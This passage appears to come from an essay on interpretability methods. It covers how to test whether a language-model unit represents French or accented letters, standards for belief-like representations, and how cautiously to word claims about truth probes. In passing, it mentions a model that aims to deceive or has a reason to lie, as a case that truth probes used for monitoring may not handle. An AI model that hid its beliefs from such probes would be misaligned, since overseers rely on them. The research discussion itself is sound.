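Recent experiments meet some of these conditions. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, which is close to a modify intervention. In their experiment with concepts such as elephants, they used an equally strong swap of the rest of the vector as a baseline. The rhyme experiments by Maar and colleagues, also from 2026, did well on expected changes, since steering the model towards a different noun also changed "an" to "a". Neither team was correcting a mistake about an input. Chen and colleagues came closer to that in 2023, when they slightly improved a model's answers by pushing a city's activations towards its true coordinates.

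### Standards for beliefs and for neurons

Testing whether a feature represents truth is harder than testing whether it represents French or grammatical number. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) give four standards for counting an internal state as something like a belief, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

*Accuracy* requires the beliefs a probe decodes to be mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. This excludes contested questions, such as whether humans have free will, which are often the ones people most want to ask about. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but truth is easier to check than reasonableness, and true beliefs better explain why a model succeeds.

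*Coherence* requires that a statement and its negation get opposite answers, and that "the cup is to the right of the dog" get the same answer as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The decoding method must also work for combinations of statements. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the correct answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model won't assign a high probability to both "the number is even" and "the number is not even".

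*Uniformity* requires that the same decoding method work for cities, numbers and every other subject. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence that models fall short of this in Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction for truth sometimes differs between positive and negative statements about cities. They call uniformity a pragmatic standard, because a model might track truth piecemeal, which would be of little use to anyone monitoring it.

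*Use* requires that the state guide the output as a belief would. Suppose someone who doesn't want to get wet in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher moves the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model might recommend the newspaper instead. This is harder to test than the use of grammatical number, because the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. A model that aims to deceive also does better with true beliefs, but it will say different things from an honest model with the same beliefs.

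Herrmann and Levinstein find Harding's third condition redundant for their purpose, since a state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. They also acknowledge that no single standard is enough. On uncontroversial questions, the true statements are also the ones that are both true and easy to verify online, so a test of accuracy can't distinguish the two properties. What most Westerners believe is coherent enough to pass a test of coherence. Even all four standards together might not separate truth from common opinion, because a state that tracked common opinion could be accurate, fairly coherent, uniform across subjects and used in the right way, except on popular falsehoods.

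Neuroscientists have standards for this kind of problem. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) sorts the evidence by whether a neural response is sensitive to a feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. The definitions in *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) show how sensitivity can mislead. People are less certain how a bar is tilted when the image has low contrast, so a neural signal of that uncertainty should change with contrast. But if the signal represents uncertainty and not contrast, it should also follow uncertainty when contrast is fixed. Invariance also requires a control: a response is invariant to a feature if it is unrelated to that feature after controlling for what the response is supposed to represent. Cells in primary visual cortex that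 respond to a bar's orientation are not invariant to its position, but object representations in inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area, are invariant to position.

The table of the French unit's firings already allows this test. If we look separately at passages with and without accents, the unit's firing carries only about 0.007 bits of information about whether a passage is French. If we hold the language fixed instead, the firing carries about 0.29 bits about accents. So the unit is sensitive to both, but almost invariant to French once we control for accents. These figures cover only what makes the unit fire, not whether it is functional.

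### A protocol for the French unit

To test whether accents make the unit fire, a researcher could remove the accents from 500 French passages. If accents are responsible, the unit should go from firing on nearly all the passages to firing on roughly one in ten, as it does on French that never had any. But the model has rarely seen "ete" for "été", and the tokenizer may split it differently, so the unit might stop firing because of the odd spelling. To check this, the researcher could also test ordinary French sentences that happen to contain no accents, and accented French sentences with a few other letters changed. If the unit rarely fires on the first set but fires on the second, odd spelling isn't the explanation.

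Next, she adds accents to English. Scattering them at random ("thé cät") tests whether the unit responds to any accented letter, but the result is unlike normal text. English sentences that mention São Paulo or Beyoncé are more natural. She should test words borrowed from French, such as "café", separately. If the unit fires on "café" but not on "São Paulo", it may be responding to French *words* in any language, a possibility that neither label covers.

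The remaining tests concern how later layers use the unit. The researcher switches it on in Spanish passages without accents and measures the change in probability of "avec", which is French but has no accent, and "también", which is Spanish and has one. "Avec" should become more probable if later layers use the unit as a sign of French, and "también" if they use it as a sign of accents. She compares the result with the effect of changes of the same size in random directions, and repeats the test with any other French detectors switched off in case they are compensating for changes to the unit.

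Finally, she switches the unit off on accented Spanish. If its firing there is an error about the language, the loss should fall, and the lost probability should go to Spanish words. Probes on the rest of the vector should still find the accents. On the other label the unit was already right, so this test gives her nothing to correct. To test that label, she needs Spanish passages whose accents the unit missed, and she switches it on. (She would have to collect more text, since the unit missed none of the 45 accented passages that weren't French.)

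| Test | Result that favours French | Result that favours accented letters |
|---|---|---|
| Remove accents from French | Unit goes on firing | Unit falls silent |
| Add accents to English | Unit stays silent | Unit fires |
| Switch unit on in unaccented Spanish | "Avec" becomes more probable | "También" becomes more probable |
| Switch unit off in accented Spanish | Loss falls | Loss rises |
| Switch unit on where it missed Spanish accents | Loss rises | Loss falls |

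Given the assumptions about the unit so far, the first two tests should favour accented letters and the other three should favour French. These results wouldn't conflict, because the first two tests measure what activates the unit and the others measure what its activation does. The theories differ over which of these determines content.

| Theory | Evidence it relies on | Verdict on the unit |
|---|---|---|
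| Informational (Dretske) | First two tests | Accented letters |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | First two tests, and whether each response would survive the loss of the other | Accented letters, or the tokens that contain them |
| Functional-role | All five tests, and the unit's effects in combination with others | Depends on whether other units override it |
| Structural | Whether the model relies on how the French direction lies relative to those for other languages | None for a single unit |
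| Producer-based teleosemantics (Neander) | First two tests, and training history | Accented letters |
| Consumer-based teleosemantics (Millikan, Shea) | Last three tests, and training history | French |
| Deployment functions (Williams) | All five tests, judged by what people use the model for | Depends on the use |
| Content as gloss (Egan) | Whichever tests bear on the researcher's question | Either |

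The last three tests depend on the choice of task. They support French as the unit's content if a good output is one that predicts the next token. But if the company uses the model to find records with accented letters, switching the unit off on a Spanish record would make the model miss a record it should have found. The same change that corrected an error in next-token prediction would cause an error in the search.

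Harding builds this relativity in by stipulating the task, which lets her avoid asking whether a model's states represent anything independently of human interpretation. Yetman objects that stipulating the task makes attributions less general than they should be. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but it would also explain how she gets between any other two places in the city. A researcher can partly satisfy both by running the tests on several tasks. If the unit works as a sign of French when the model predicts text, chooses a language to reply in and decides whether a translation is needed, the claim that it represents French explains much more than it would for prediction alone.

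### What the finished network can't show

The verdicts for Neander, Millikan and Shea are provisional because their theories make content depend on a history that interventions can't recover. The random file that matched a trained network, for example, would respond to interventions in the same way without ever having been trained.

The best substitute is a record of training. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. At each checkpoint, a researcher can repeat the five tests and see whether the unit responded to accents before later layers began to use it. She can also calculate how each kind of passage was changing the weights. In the simplified network, *p* is the probability of French after the unit fires. If *p* is 0.2 at a checkpoint, the 90 French passages push the unit's connection to French words up by 90 × 0.8 = 72, and the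 other 45 push it down by 45 × 0.2 = 9.

The weights that make the unit respond to é better distinguish the two labels. If the unit helped by indicating accents, both accented French and accented Spanish would have strengthened that response. If it helped by indicating French, the French passages would have strengthened it and the Spanish ones weakened it. This test reconstructs the training history from a sample of checkpoints, and it also requires the training text or something close to it.

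Retraining from an early checkpoint adds another kind of evidence. The researcher could leave out the French text in one run and the accented Spanish in another. If the unit forms in the second run but not the first, the French text probably produced it. This experiment shows what would have happened under different training, which is good but not conclusive evidence of what did happen. Fodor's theory excludes this kind of evidence altogether.

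Designers' and users' purposes leave even less trace in the weights. The evidence for them is outside the network, and includes the instructions a company gave its raters, the criteria it used to decide that a model was ready, the product's description and records of what people ask the model to do. Purposes can change while the weights stay the same, so a claim based on purposes should specify a deployment and a date.

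### How much to claim

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim about the French unit. The figures in the table assume the results described above.

| Evidence | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| The passages that activate the unit most | "Most of the passages that activate this unit most strongly are French." |
| A successful probe that fails on random labels | "On text like our sample, activations in this layer carry at least 0.42 bits of information about whether a passage is French." |
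| Inputs that separate rival labels | "The unit fires on accented letters in every language we tested, and seldom on French without them." |
| Interventions with controls and the expected effects | "When the model predicts text, later layers use the unit as a sign of French." |
| Corrections that improve the output | "When the model predicts text, the unit's firing on Spanish acts as a mistake about the language." |
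| Training records | "Training kept the unit because it helped predict French text." |

Using "represents" in the strict sense starts to be reasonable in the fourth row, if the researcher names the task and the rival contents she has tested. For earlier rows, "carries information about" or "fires on" is more accurate. Even the last row wouldn't persuade someone who agrees with Neander, so it's better to report both what activates a unit and what its activation does than to choose one label.

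Claims about truth probes need the same care, because people are likely to rely on them. To claim that a probe reads the model's beliefs, a researcher would need good results on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. If she has tested the probe only on statements about cities, she could claim that its direction separates the true ones from the false ones, including negated statements, and that moving activations along it changes whether the model answers TRUE or FALSE. She should also say so if she hasn't tested it on popular falsehoods, or on a model that has a reason to lie.
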